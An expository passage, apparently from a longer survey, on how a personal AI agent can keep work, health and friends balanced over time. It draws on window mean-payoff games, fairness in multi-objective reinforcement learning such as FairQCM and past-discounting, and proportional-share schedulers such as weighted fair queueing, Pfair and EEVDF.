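Suppose an agent must give friends at least one evening in every calendar week. It chooses the Monday of the first week and the Sunday of the second. Both weeks pass the check, but the user goes twelve days in between without seeing friends. In general, blocks of *p* days allow a gap of up to 2*p* − 2 days. Whether a plan passes also depends on where the blocks begin. If weeks ran from Tuesday to Monday, the same plan would fail.

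A sliding window removes this loophole by applying the rule to every run of seven consecutive days, so the longest possible gap is six days. Fixed blocks can achieve the same gap only if they are four days long, because 2 × 4 − 2 = 6. But then the agent has to provide an evening with friends every four days on average instead of every seven, which is 75% more. The sliding window requires a little more memory, since the agent must know when it last served each value, not just how often it has done so this week.

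Measuring balance by shares causes a different problem for sliding windows, because a plan can pass with a window of three evenings and fail with a window of four. If log B repeats forever, every three consecutive evenings give each value a third, but no four consecutive evenings do.

*Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2013) avoids this by letting the window close early. It studies games in which an agent and an opponent, which stands for whatever the agent does not control, move along a graph. Each move yields a list of numbers, one per objective. In such games, the agent usually aims for a long-run average, or mean payoff, above some threshold.

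A long-run average puts no limit on delays. Suppose an agent skips an evening with friends and makes up for it a day later, then skips another and makes up for it after two days, then after three, and so on. It never falls more than one evening behind, so the long-run share is exactly right, but the wait keeps growing. Chatterjee and colleagues give the example of a server that handles two types of request and should visibly balance them within a reasonable time.

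They call a window good if, for each objective, the average over the next *l* steps reaches the threshold for some *l* no greater than a maximum *L*. The value of *l* may differ between objectives. They then define four aims:

| Aim | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Direct fixed window | For a given *L*, a good window starts at every step |
| Fixed window | For a given *L*, a good window starts at every step from some point on |
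| Direct bounded window | Some *L* exists for which a good window starts at every step |
| Bounded window | Some *L* exists for which a good window starts at every step from some point on |

If each value is due a third of the evenings, an evening counts as +2 for a value it serves and −1 for a value it doesn't. A window closes as soon as its sum is no longer negative. In log B, the longest window is −1, −1, +2, so *L* = 3 is enough. In log A, the longest window is eight evenings at −1 followed by four at +2, so *L* has to be 12. A plan that passes at *L* = 3 also passes at *L* = 4, because its windows still close within three evenings.

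For each value, the agent only needs to remember the current deficit and the number of steps left to clear it. It does not have to track every window separately, because when a window closes for the first time, every window that opened after it has closed as well. The earlier window's sum was negative until then, so the later steps must have made up the difference.

### How hard such guarantees are to compute

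Chatterjee and colleagues ask how hard it is to decide whether the agent can achieve these aims against any opponent.

| Question | One objective | Several objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent guarantee the long-run average? | In both NP and coNP, with no polynomial-time method known when they wrote | coNP-complete |
| Can it do so within a given window? | Polynomial in the size of the game and the window | EXPTIME-complete |
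| Is there any window within which it can? | In both NP and coNP, and at least as hard as the long-run average | No primitive recursive algorithm |

An EXPTIME-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. A problem with no primitive recursive algorithm is far harder, because the time needed outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials. So with several values, testing a chosen window is much easier than finding out whether a suitable one exists.

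The exponential growth comes from the memory. With a window of seven steps and numbers no larger than 2, each value has up to 15 possible deficits and 7 possible deadlines, or 105 combinations. For every situation the agent can be in, three values have over a million combinations and six have over a trillion. Many of these never occur in practice, and no opponent is arranging the user's calendar to upset the plan. *Life is Random, Time is Not* (2019) replaces the opponent with chance, and *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines guarantees that hold whatever happens with guarantees that hold with probability one.

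For a single objective, an agent that can keep the long-run average strictly above the threshold can also guarantee meeting the threshold within some fixed window. A window of (*n* − 1)(*nM* + 1) steps is enough, where *n* is the number of situations and *M* is the largest number on any move. With ten situations and numbers up to 2, that is 189 steps, so the guaranteed window can be far too long to reassure a user.

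### Temporal pluralism

Klassen and colleagues apply the fairness scheme to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with people's values. They call a system temporally pluralistic if it reflects different stakeholders' values at different times. In their restaurant example, the status function counts how many times each friend has been to their preferred type of restaurant, and the score is the product of the counts from all the checks.

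If each friend gets two restaurants out of every ten, the first check contributes 2⁵ = 32 and the second 4⁵ = 1,024. If one friend gets none of the first ten, the whole score is zero, whatever happens later. If that friend instead gets none of the second ten, that friend's count stays at 2 instead of rising to 4. The measure thus penalizes early neglect much more than the same neglect later on. It also gives the swinging and one-sided plans the same score, 99,225, because the products it multiplies are the same for both. Klassen and colleagues mention combining each person's results over time before comparing people as an alternative.

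The simplest version of temporal pluralism satisfies each person for a fair fraction of the time. This is related to distributional pluralism, from work on language models by Sorensen and others. A language model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a reference population would. If 30% of that population prefers a certain kind of answer, the model gives that kind about 30% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly.

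But correct proportions do not prevent long gaps. An agent that picked work, health or friends at random each evening, with equal probability, would give friends no evenings in about 6% of weeks. It would leave out at least one of the three in about 17% of weeks. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a more structured method, such as taking turns, may be necessary when some periods matter more than others.

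Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose evaluating AI systems with social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. One of their questions is whether a system systematically disregards some stakeholders over a longer period. For example, a chatbot that recommends degree programs might repeatedly leave out a university with suitable courses. They write that this violates "some definition of temporal fairness", but they do not say how many omissions it would take. They also describe a proportional standard, under which a group that makes up a given percentage of stakeholders should influence at least that percentage of decisions. The exact rule depends, among other things, on whether the number of decisions is fixed in advance.

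Two other 2026 papers consider how values change. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* cites Klassen and colleagues, who point out that a pluralistic set of answers may stop being pluralistic as people's values shift, but it does not solve this problem. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* proposes filtering an AI system's decisions through a "jury" of models of individual people's preferences, and adding new models as society's values develop.

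A personal agent would have to deal with both problems at once. If a user has turned down every invitation from friends for two months, the tally shows a large shortfall, but not whether the user has neglected those friends or come to care less about seeing them. An agent that tries to make up the shortfall will fill the calendar with evenings the user may no longer want, while one that assumes the user's values have changed will stop suggesting them.

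## Remembering what each value has already received

The policies behind logs A and B both depend on memory. An agent that stays with a value until it has had four evenings must count evenings, and an agent that picks the value that has waited longest must know when each value last had its turn. The calendar alone is not enough, because on the seventh evening, a Sunday, it may be equally empty in both logs, even though the tallies are (4, 2, 0) in A and (2, 2, 2) in B. Suppose the agent has three evenings left and is maximizing the product of the tallies. From (2, 2, 2) it can start with work and still reach the best result, 27, but from (4, 2, 0) starting with work limits it to 20, when the best result is 24.

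The agent's service record is the tally that distinguishes these two Sundays. An agent generally needs one if its window is longer than one step and its balance measure is not a weighted sum, because what an action adds to the score then depends on what the window already contains. With a one-step window, earlier service doesn't count.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which ignoring the past reverses the decision. Its measure gives smaller totals larger weights, here 0.8 for the smaller total and 0.2 for the larger. An agent has already collected 10 for the first value and 0 for the second, and has one action left.

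| Action yields | Score of the action alone | Totals with the past included | Score of the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 2 | (10, 10) | 10 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | (15, 5) | 7 |

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, add chance to the problem. An episode first yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses which total to raise by 4. If the score is the smaller total, an agent with a record of the first reward always scores 4. An agent without one chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2, whether it always makes the same choice or chooses at random. They also point out that the agent doesn't need a record when it can tell the totals from its current situation, as it can in a fully predictable world. For example, a fixed rota with work on Mondays and health on Tuesdays works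 without a record as long as nothing is cancelled.

### Putting the totals into the state

Most reinforcement learning algorithms that estimate the worth of actions rely on the Bellman equation:

*V*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of E[*r*(*s*, *a*) + *γV*(*s*′)]

Here *s* is the state, or the agent's current situation, *s*′ is the next state, *r* is the reward and *γ* is the discount factor. The equation defines the worth of a state, *V*, as the reward of the best action plus the discounted worth of the state that follows. The agent can forget how it reached *s*, because earlier rewards add the same amount to every option.

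This fails when the balance measure *u* is non-linear. If *z* is the list of totals so far, the final score is *u*(*z* + future service), which generally does not split into separate past and future parts. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) and Vamplew and colleagues both describe fixing this by adding the past rewards to the state. The agent then treats "Sunday, nothing booked, (4, 2, 0)" and "Sunday, nothing booked, (2, 2, 2)" as different states.

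The reward has to change too, for example to the credit that Kim and colleagues give each action, *u*(*z* + *r*) − *u*(*z*). When these rewards are added up, everything except the final and the starting score cancels. From (2, 2, 2), one evening each for work, health and friends raises the product from 8 to 12, 18 and 27. The rewards are 4, 6 and 9, which add up to 27 − 8 = 19. The Bellman equation holds again on the larger state:

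*V*(*s*, *z*) = max over actions *a* of E[*u*(*z* + *r*) − *u*(*z*) + *V*(*s*′, *z* + *r*)]

This version has no discounting, and the state includes the number of steps left. The agent could instead receive the whole score at the end of the episode, but then it would be harder for the agent to learn which actions contributed to the score.

A designer can also give a record to an agent that has already finished training. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) leave the original policy unchanged and adjust the probability of each action with a score that a second network computes from the totals. One trained agent could then serve many users with different ideas of balance. The paper contrasts ordinary reinforcement learning policies, which respond only to the current state, with language models, whose earlier output stays in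 their context, at least until the context runs out.

### How much the record helps in tests

A policy that uses the totals can always do at least as well as one that doesn't, because it can ignore them. The proof by Siddique and colleagues establishes only this, although they describe the result as a "higher" score. After the (10, 0) example, they tested their approach in three simulations: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering gold, gems and stones on a grid, and advertising seven products. In the wildlife simulation, the version of their algorithm that used accrued rewards achieved more balanced populations and a higher welfare score than the version that didn't. A third version, which also chose actions at random from a learned distribution, did better still.

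The size of the benefit is hard to judge. The reported figures measure the range of trade-offs that each version's policies cover, in units that differ between simulations. They were 2.34 with accrued rewards and 2.22 without for wildlife, 20.38 and 16.92 for gathering, and 10.51 and 10.45 for advertising. Only the gap for gathering is clearly larger than the variation between runs. But in that simulation the state already included the number of each resource collected, so both versions had some kind of record. The gain must therefore come at least partly from how the algorithm used that record.

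The tests also judged policies by their average totals. Kim and colleagues show that the best policy under this measure does not depend on the totals so far, provided it may act at random. Judging each episode separately would better show how useful it is to keep a record of those totals.

### FairQCM and its counterfactual memories

Adding totals to the state gives the agent much more to learn. With three values and twelve evenings, an evening can begin with any of 364 different tallies, and the agent has to learn what to do for each one. Alamdari and colleagues designed an algorithm called Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories, or FairQCM, to speed up this learning. Q-learning estimates the long-run worth of each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. FairQCM makes several corrections from one step, because simple arithmetic gives the effect of an action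 on any tally. In the evenings example, it would work as follows.

1. The agent starts from its real memory, say (4, 2, 0), and selects some other memories it might have had, such as (2, 2, 2) and (3, 2, 1).
2. It acts and observes the result. Suppose it invites the user's friends and they accept.
3. It updates its real memory to (4, 2, 1) and computes the reward, which is the balance score of the new tally.
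4. It works out what the same result would have done to the other memories. They would have become (2, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 2), each with its own reward.
5. For all three memories, it moves its estimate of the worth of inviting friends toward the reward plus the discounted worth of the best next action.

The agent has to select the other memories before it knows the result. Otherwise it could bias its estimates. For example, an agent that imagined alternatives only after winning a lottery would overestimate its chances of winning. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the version that stores estimates in a table converges to the best policy with probability one if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the corrections shrink at a suitable rate.

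The method assumes that the tally does not affect how the world responds. That is reasonable for doughnuts, but friends who have not heard from the user for months may be less likely to accept an invitation. If the agent learned from an acceptance as if it had come after months of silence, it would overestimate how likely friends are to accept after such a gap. To avoid this, a designer would have to include the state of the friendship in the description of the world and leave it unchanged in the imagined cases.

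The convergence proof also requires a finite memory. Alamdari and colleagues show that a finite memory is enough if and only if the status function has finitely many possible results and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can work out the current result from the history. A tally that restarts every week meets this condition. With three values and seven evenings, only 84 tallies are possible at the start of an evening. A tally that runs forever does not meet the condition, although they add that an agent may not run long enough in practice for this to matter.

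### Doughnuts and loans

In their first experiment, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. The reward at each step is the sum of log(tally + 1) over the customers, or zero if the agent wastes the doughnut. They compared several kinds of memory, running each method ten times for 1,000 episodes.

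| Agent | What it remembers |
|---|---|
| Full | Every customer's total |
| Min | Every total minus the smallest total |
| Reset | Every total, set back to zero whenever all are equal |
| RNN | No explicit record, but a recurrent network that can learn to carry information forward |
| FairQCM | Every customer's total, plus up to 32 counterfactual memories per step |

FairQCM had the highest accumulated score among the learning agents. The recurrent network beat some of the others and was quicker to stop wasting doughnuts, which Alamdari and colleagues attribute to its focus on the recent past. FairQCM also did best in a smaller test with three customers and twelve steps, the same size as the evenings example. It needs less real experience but not less computation. In the larger test, it learned from batches of 2,048 real and imagined experiences, while the agents with the other explicit records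 used batches of 64.

The second experiment simulates a bank that makes 40 loans, one per step, to four people in two groups. Each person's credit score is their probability of repaying, and it starts at 0.5 in one group and 0.9 in the other. The score rises by 0.1 after a repaid loan and falls by 0.1 after a default. The reward is the negative of the difference between the two groups' loan counts, with large penalties for lending to someone who hasn't applied and for missing a profit margin of 10%. All the methods reached the margin, and FairQCM achieved the best balance. It stored only the difference between the groups' totals, which is enough because the balance score depends only on that difference.

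### Letting old service fade

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a different way to keep the record manageable. At each step, the agent multiplies every value's old record by a memory factor *m* and adds the new service *x*:

*Z*(*t*) = *m* · *Z*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*)

With *m* = 0 the agent remembers only the current step, and with *m* = 1 it remembers every step equally. The paper drew partly on evidence that people give old unfairness less weight, but its main argument is about the size of the record.

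Suppose a value can receive at most *c* per step. With *m* = 1, its record can reach *tc* after *t* steps, which grows without limit. With *m* below 1, unrolling the rule gives

*Z*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *m* · *x*(*t* − 1) + *m*² · *x*(*t* − 2) + … ≤ *c* · (1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = *c*/(1 − *m*)

however long the agent runs. If the agent rounds each record to a fixed precision, the number of possible records grows with time in the first case and stays fixed in the second. The number of values enters as an exponent in both.

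A plain average stays within bounds, but to update it the agent must also track the number of steps it covers, which keeps growing. Each new step also counts for less, so after 1,000 steps the latest has a weight of only 1/1,000. In a discounted average, the latest step's weight settles at 1 − *m*. Kumar and Yeoh also give a more general condition that allows records to fade at different speeds, so the record for exercise could fade faster than the one for old friendships.

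### From steps to days

The memory factor *m* is easier to interpret as an effective window or a half-life. The effective window, 1/(1 − *m*), is the sum of all the weights, so it is roughly the number of recent steps that count. The half-life, ln(½)/ln(*m*), is the number of steps after which service counts for half as much. Both are shown below for an agent that takes 100 actions a day.

| Effective window | In steps | Memory factor | Half-life |
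|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 0.99 | 69 steps (0.7 days) |
| 7 days | 700 | 0.9986 | 485 steps (4.9 days) |
| 30 days | 3,000 | 0.99967 | 2,079 steps (21 days) |
| 1 year | 36,500 | 0.99997 | 25,300 steps (253 days) |

The memory factor needs several decimal places. If a designer rounded 0.9986 to 0.999, the window would grow from seven days to ten.

With an effective window of seven days, the last seven days account for 63% of the total weight, and older service makes up the other 37%. For the last seven days to account for 95%, the memory factor has to be about 0.9957, which is an effective window of only 2.3 days. Unlike a sliding window, though, a fading record has no cutoff at which an old evening suddenly stops counting, and it requires storing just one number per value.

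If the record fades with each action, busy days also erase more of the past. With a seven-day window, old service loses 13% of its weight on a day with 100 actions and 35% on a day with 300. A very busy week of work could erase much of the record of neglected friends. A designer can avoid this by making the record fade with time instead. But a recorded shortfall of four evenings with friends would still shrink to two in about five days, even if the user spent no evenings with them, and the agent may then abandon a plan to make up for it.

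*Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that watch such records from outside. It presents discounted averages as a middle ground between judging single decisions, each of which favors somebody, and using a long-run average, which can hide the deliberate starvation of one party. In general, a monitor with finite memory cannot decide exactly whether a discounted sum lies within given limits, but it can decide approximately if the user tolerates a small error. One reason is that the monitor has no record of what happened before it started. With a seven-day window, that unknown past still has a weight of 37% after one week and falls below 5% only after three. A new personal agent also lacks this history unless it asks the user how the previous weeks went.

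### Ten recipients, two of them advantaged

Kumar and Yeoh tested this on an agent that hands out two items per step among ten recipients. An item's value to a recipient varies at random between 0 and 1 for eight of them and between 0.8 and 1 for the other two, so an agent that looks for large immediate gains favors those two. The reward weights the total service at each step by 0.1 and the change in the balance measure, which is either the minimum or the logarithm of the product, by 0.9. They trained agents with memory factors of 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1 on episodes of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps, with ten runs of a million steps for each combination. They then compared inequality in the undiscounted totals.

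| Memory | Result |
|---|---|
| None (*m* = 0) | High inequality at every episode length |
| Fading (*m* between 0 and 1) | Low inequality even over 10,000 steps, if the factor suits the measure |
| Full (*m* = 1) | Good up to 500 steps, then worse, and at 10,000 steps no better than no memory |

A factor of 0.9, which gives an effective window of ten steps, was enough with the product. With the minimum, the agent needed a factor of 0.99, because the reward changes only when the agent helps the worst-off recipient and so gives it less guidance. With a factor of 0.999, the agent behaved much like the full-memory agent for about 1,000 steps, after which it improved and the full-memory agent collapsed.

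A memory of ten steps can produce balance over 10,000 steps, probably because the same two recipients have the advantage throughout. In that case, an agent that keeps correcting recent imbalances also prevents a lasting one. A user's life can be less regular. If a user works every evening for three months each spring, an agent with a short memory will have forgotten most of that by summer.

### Is full memory unworkable?

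Kumar and Yeoh conclude that full memory is "computationally intractable" over long horizons. Their experiment supports the weaker claim that an agent with full memory needs more training. A million training steps is 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. One run took about five minutes on a desktop computer. In their appendix, they note that some of the poorly performing agents seemed to be catching up near the end of training. They say full memory should work given enough time, though they expect that time to grow with the horizon.

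Another possible explanation for the failure of full memory with the product is that the reward for balance shrinks as the totals grow. One more unit of service to a recipient with a total of *z* adds about 1/*z* to the logarithm of the product. With weights of 0.9 for balance and 0.1 for service, the reward for balance equals the reward for service when *z* is 9, and is about 1% of it when *z* is 900. In an episode of 10,000 steps, an even division would take every recipient past 900. So even an agent that learned perfectly would give less and less weight to balance. With the minimum, raising the lowest total by one always earns the same reward, so the failure of full memory there is better evidence that large totals are hard to learn from.

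The number of states grows faster with the horizon when there are more totals to track. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tracks one total, rounded to multiples of some unit. The number of states is the original number times the horizon divided by the unit, so doubling the horizon only doubles it. With three values and one evening at a time, a twelve-evening episode has 364 possible tallies, and a year has about 8.2 million. That is a lot for a table, but a neural network doesn't need to be trained on every tally if it can learn that similar tallies call for similar actions.

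An agent can also store only the differences between totals, as the Min agent in the doughnut shop does, which avoids large numbers without forgetting anything relevant. If three values take turns, no total is more than one ahead of the smallest, so only seven sets of differences can occur, even over a lifetime. Kumar and Yeoh's proof that full memory grows without limit is about the totals themselves. The differences also grow if the agent keeps serving a single value, which may well happen early in training, but a designer could treat all differences above some limit as the same.

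Whether an agent can remember only the differences between the values' totals, and not the totals themselves, depends on how it measures balance. The differences are enough if it maximizes the smallest total, because adding the same amount to every total raises the minimum by that amount whatever the agent does next, so its best choice stays the same. They are not enough if it maximizes the product of the totals. Suppose the agent can give one hour to the value that is behind or two hours to the one that is ahead. If the totals are 1 and 3 hours, helping the value that is behind gives the larger product (6 against 5). If they are 11 and 13 hours, the difference is the same, but helping the value that is ahead gives the larger product (165 against 156).

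| Totals so far | One hour to the value behind | Two hours to the value ahead |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (2, 3), product 6 | (1, 5), product 5 |
| (11, 13) | (12, 13), product 156 | (11, 15), product 165 |

The difference is two hours in both rows, but the better choice changes. If every evening serves exactly one value, the agent can calculate the totals from the differences and the number of evenings so far. Otherwise, it has to store the totals.

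The example also shows that the same gap carries less weight in the product of full totals as the years pass. A user who minds a gap of eight evenings as much in the fifth year as in the first would be better served by the minimum, or by a record that fades. The reasons to let a record fade therefore have more to do with what the user wants than with what a computer can store.

### A value adopted late

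Kumar and Yeoh's other argument against full memory is about latecomers. In their example, Alice is the only recipient for ten steps and Bob joins at step 11. An agent with full memory then gives Bob everything until his total matches hers. Kumar and Yeoh suggest this could be unfair to Alice, because she took nothing from Bob while he was absent.

For a personal agent, Bob is a value that the user has just adopted. Suppose the agent has rotated 60 evenings among work, health and friends when the user takes up the piano, and that it always serves the value with the smallest record. The number of evenings in a row that go to the piano depends on the memory:

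| Record | Evenings in a row for the piano |
|---|---|
| Effective window of 7 evenings | 2 |
| Effective window of 30 evenings | 8 |
| Full | 20 |

Few people who take up the piano want to give up everything else for 20 evenings. The agent can avoid this and still keep its full record of how it has treated work, health and friends. It could start the piano's record at the average of the others, which would add the piano to the rotation without making up for the evenings before the user started playing.

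A different starting point may be right if the value is new only to the agent. A user who mentions in March that they have been neglecting their sister since last summer may well want the agent to make up for some of it. The agent's record begins at zero whether the user has just started caring about something or has cared all along, so the agent has to ask which is true. With a fading record, the agent treats both cases alike and does only limited catching up in either.

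### Observing rewards after deployment

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent no longer needs rewards once its training is over, as long as its task stays the same. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with a service record still needs them, even if it never learns anything again, because the record consists of the rewards it has received. Rewards are easy to provide in a video game or in online trading, but harder to provide for robots whose training relies on thermal cameras or motion capture to measure success. If those sensors are missing or fail after deployment, the agent can no longer follow its policy, even if it can still perceive its surroundings. The add-on for trained agents by Siddique and colleagues also assumes that the agent can observe the reward for each objective during use.

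A personal agent can count the evenings it has reserved for friends, but it may not have data on whether the user went, or went and spent the evening answering email. If it counts every reserved evening in full, it may overestimate how much time the user has given to friendship and wrongly treat the user's values as balanced.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions after deployment. Predictions of the average reward can be enough if the measure applies to average totals, but they can mislead an agent that must balance each episode. In an extension of the earlier example, the agent chooses between two routes. The first yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, followed by a chance to add 4 to either total. The second always yields (3, 3). An agent that observes its rewards should take the first route, because it can correct the imbalance and score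 4. A reward model predicts the average, (2, 2), for the random part of that route, so an agent that relies on the model can't determine which total to raise and scores only 2 on average. It should take the second route, which scores 3.

They conclude that an agent that will not observe rewards once deployed should train with predicted rewards from the start, so that it learns to prefer the second route. For a personal agent, this would mean favoring activities with predictable effects. A weekly dinner with the same friend is easier to record correctly than a conference, where the user might see old friends or only work.

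## Turn-taking rules that limit how far a value falls behind

A processor core runs one program at a time, and a network link carries one packet at a time. Engineers who design schedulers for them face much the same problem as the assistant with its twelve evenings, and they have proved limits on how far any program or sender can fall behind. Their rules compare what each program or sender has received with what it would have received under an ideal division, and keep the difference small at every step, so they don't need a window.

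In the ideal division, every program runs all the time at a speed equal to its share. A user who wants half of all evenings for work and a quarter each for health and friends would then spend half of every minute on work. Stoica, Abdel-Wahab and colleagues write in *A Proportional Share Resource Allocation Algorithm for Real-Time, Time-Shared Systems* that real processors can't do this because switching takes time and some operations must finish once started. Both reasons apply to evenings too. Schedulers therefore hand out whole turns and use the ideal only for comparison.

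The difference between the two is the lag. If value *i* has share *s*ᵢ and has received *x*ᵢ(*t*) of the first *t* evenings, then

lagᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ · *t* − *x*ᵢ(*t*).

A positive lag means that the value is behind, and a negative lag means that it is ahead. With shares of ½, ¼ and ¼, the schedule work, health, work, friends gives these lags:

| After evening | Activity | Lag of work | Lag of health | Lag of friends |
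|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Health | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Work | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Friends | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every lag stays between −1 and 1 and returns to zero after four evenings, so the user can repeat the schedule forever without any value falling further behind. The lags in each row add up to zero because each evening adds one to both the total due and the total received, so one value can be ahead only if another is behind.

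With equal shares, no lag in log B exceeds two thirds of an evening, while in log A, friends are 2⅔ evenings behind before their first turn. Lag also continues to reflect old gaps. The less busy lecturer described by Torres and colleagues has taught 2.5 fewer courses than an equal share. If the department splits all later courses evenly, that lag stays at 2.5, although their fairness score keeps rising.

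### Limits on one side and on both sides

Weighted fair queueing, which Demers, Keshav and Shenker proposed for network links, calculates when each waiting packet would finish under the ideal division and sends the one that would finish first. Parekh and Gallager (1993), in *A Generalized Processor Sharing Approach to Flow Control in Integrated Services Networks*, proved that a packet finishes later than it would under the ideal division by at most the time it takes to send one packet of maximum length. No sender falls more than one such packet behind.

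They also proved that no similar limit applies to getting ahead. Suppose work has a share of one half, ten other values have a twentieth each, and every activity takes one evening. In the ideal division, work completes an evening's worth every two evenings, while each of the others needs twenty. Weighted fair queueing therefore gives the first nine evenings to work. Work is then 4.5 evenings ahead, but each of the other values is only 0.45 of an evening behind. This could easily happen to someone with one large commitment and many small interests, and checking how far each interest has fallen behind would not reveal the imbalance.

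*Proportionate Progress* (Baruah, Cohen and colleagues, 1996) defines a schedule as P-fair if every lag stays strictly between −1 and 1, which limits how far a value can get ahead as well as how far it can fall behind. After *t* turns, each value has received *s*ᵢ · *t* turns, rounded up or down. One of the paper's examples is an airline that wants some flight crews to work more often than others, but each at a steady rate.

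Their scheduler, often called Pfair, always serves urgent values, which are those that would fall a full turn behind if skipped now. It holds back any value that would get a full turn ahead if served now, and ranks the rest by the pattern of their upcoming deadlines. Baruah and colleagues show that a P-fair schedule always exists when the shares add up to the available turns. They treat service as a flow through a network of pipes with whole-number capacities. The ideal division is a flow that fits through the pipes in fractions of a turn, so by a standard theorem, a flow of the same size exists in whole turns.

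No scheduler can guarantee a limit below one turn in general. If *n* values have equal shares and take turns, the last one is 1 − 1/*n* of a turn behind just before its first turn, and this approaches one full turn as *n* grows.

Stoica and colleagues describe a simpler rule called Earliest Eligible Virtual Deadline First (EEVDF). Each program requests some amount of service. The request becomes eligible once the program is no longer ahead of where the ideal division would put it, and its deadline is when the ideal division would have completed it. The scheduler picks the eligible request with the earliest deadline. Both times are "virtual" because they are measured on a clock that slows down when more programs compete.

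In the evenings example, an evening of work has a deadline two evenings after it becomes eligible, and an evening for health or friends has a deadline four evenings after. Work therefore goes first. It is then half an evening ahead and so not eligible, and health gets the second evening. On the third, work and friends have the same deadline. If ties go to work, the result is the schedule in the table.

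If *r* is the length of a value's request and *q* is the longest turn the scheduler may give out, then

−*r* < lag < max(*r*, *q*),

provided that values join and leave with zero lag. Short requests keep service closer to the ideal, and long ones reduce the number of scheduling decisions. The formula also puts a number on the price of long blocks. If the user wants to work three evenings in a row without interruption, *q* is 3, and friends may fall almost three evenings behind even if they only ever need one evening at a time.

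Stoica and colleagues tested EEVDF on a 1990s PC with turns of 10 milliseconds. Three programs with weights of 3, 2 and 1 stayed within 10 milliseconds of the ideal, even when one of them started late. Linux began replacing its Completely Fair Scheduler with a version of EEVDF in kernel 6.6, according to the kernel documentation's *EEVDF Scheduler* page.

EEVDF also covers the case where the user drops a value. If the user gives up seeing friends after the third evening in the table, seeing friends has a lag of 0.75, and work and health are ahead by 0.5 and 0.25. The rule divides the 0.75 between work and health in proportion to their shares, which brings both lags to zero, so neither has to give up time later for having been ahead.

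### What a lag limit guarantees

A limit on lag implies a minimum amount of service in any interval, wherever it starts. Over *L* evenings, the definition of lag gives

service received = *s* · *L* − (lag at the end − lag at the start).

If both lags are between −1 and 1, they differ by less than 2, so the value receives more than *s* · *L* − 2 evenings. Friends have a share of ¼, so their lag changes in steps of ¼ and can't go beyond ¾ in either direction. This raises their minimum to *L*/4 − 1.5, rounded up.

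| Interval | Friends' share of the evenings | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 7 evenings | 1.75 | 1 |
| 30 evenings | 7.5 | 6 |
| 365 evenings | 91.25 | 90 |

A value can fall about as far behind over a month as over a year. An agent that gave friends one evening too few each week would break the lag limit within two weeks.

However, a limit on lag still allows long waits, because lag measures how many turns a value is owed rather than how many days it has waited. The guarantee for friends allows six evenings in a row without them, and a value with a share of 1/*p* can go 2*p* − 2 evenings without a turn, just as it can under a rule of one turn per fixed block. If a user wants to see an old friend on one evening in thirty, 58 evenings may pass between two visits even though the lag stays below one evening. A user who minds such waits would again need a separate limit on gaps.

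### Waiting for a good evening

These rules treat all turns as equally good. Base stations in mobile networks, where links vary in quality, often use proportional-fair scheduling instead. At each step *t*, the base station serves the user with the largest ratio

*R*ᵢ(*t*) / *T*ᵢ(*t*),

where *R*ᵢ is the data rate the user could have now and *T*ᵢ is a running average of what the user has received. If *x*ᵢ(*t*) is what the user receives at step *t*, the average changes according to

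*T*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − 1/*t*_c) · *T*ᵢ(*t*) + (1/*t*_c) · *x*ᵢ(*t*).

The time constant *t*_c is the effective window from the previous section, and 1 − 1/*t*_c is the memory factor. Serving user *i* raises the logarithm of *T*ᵢ by roughly *R*ᵢ/(*t*_c · *T*ᵢ), so serving the user with the largest *R*ᵢ/*T*ᵢ most increases the sum of the logarithms, and therefore the product of the averages.

For a personal agent, the time constant determines how long to hold out for a better opportunity. Suppose work and friends have been alternating, so that both averages are at one half. The friends then leave town, and the user can only phone them, which is worth a third of a normal evening together. The agent keeps choosing work until the average for friends has fallen to half its starting level:

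| Time constant | Evenings of work before the first phone call |
|---|---|
| 7 evenings | 5 |
| 30 evenings | 21 |
| 100 evenings | 69 |

If the friends return after ten evenings, the agent with a constant of 30 has done well to wait, because it can now arrange proper evenings with them, while the agent with a constant of 7 has already spent time on phone calls. But if they stay away for a year, a constant of 100 means more than two months without any contact. The wait also grows as the opportunity gets worse. If a call is worth only a tenth of an evening together, the agent with a constant of 30 waits 51 evenings instead of 21. Proportional-fair scheduling therefore has no fixed limit on lag, and an agent that used it would need one as a safeguard.

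### Fairness in a moving window

A user may want to check a finished schedule without knowing which rule produced it. In 2000, Koksal, Kassab and Balakrishnan, in *An Analysis of Short-Term Fairness in Wireless Media Access Protocols*, proposed sliding a window along the record of who used a channel and computing Jain's fairness index at every position:

*J* = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)² / (*n* · (*x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ²)).

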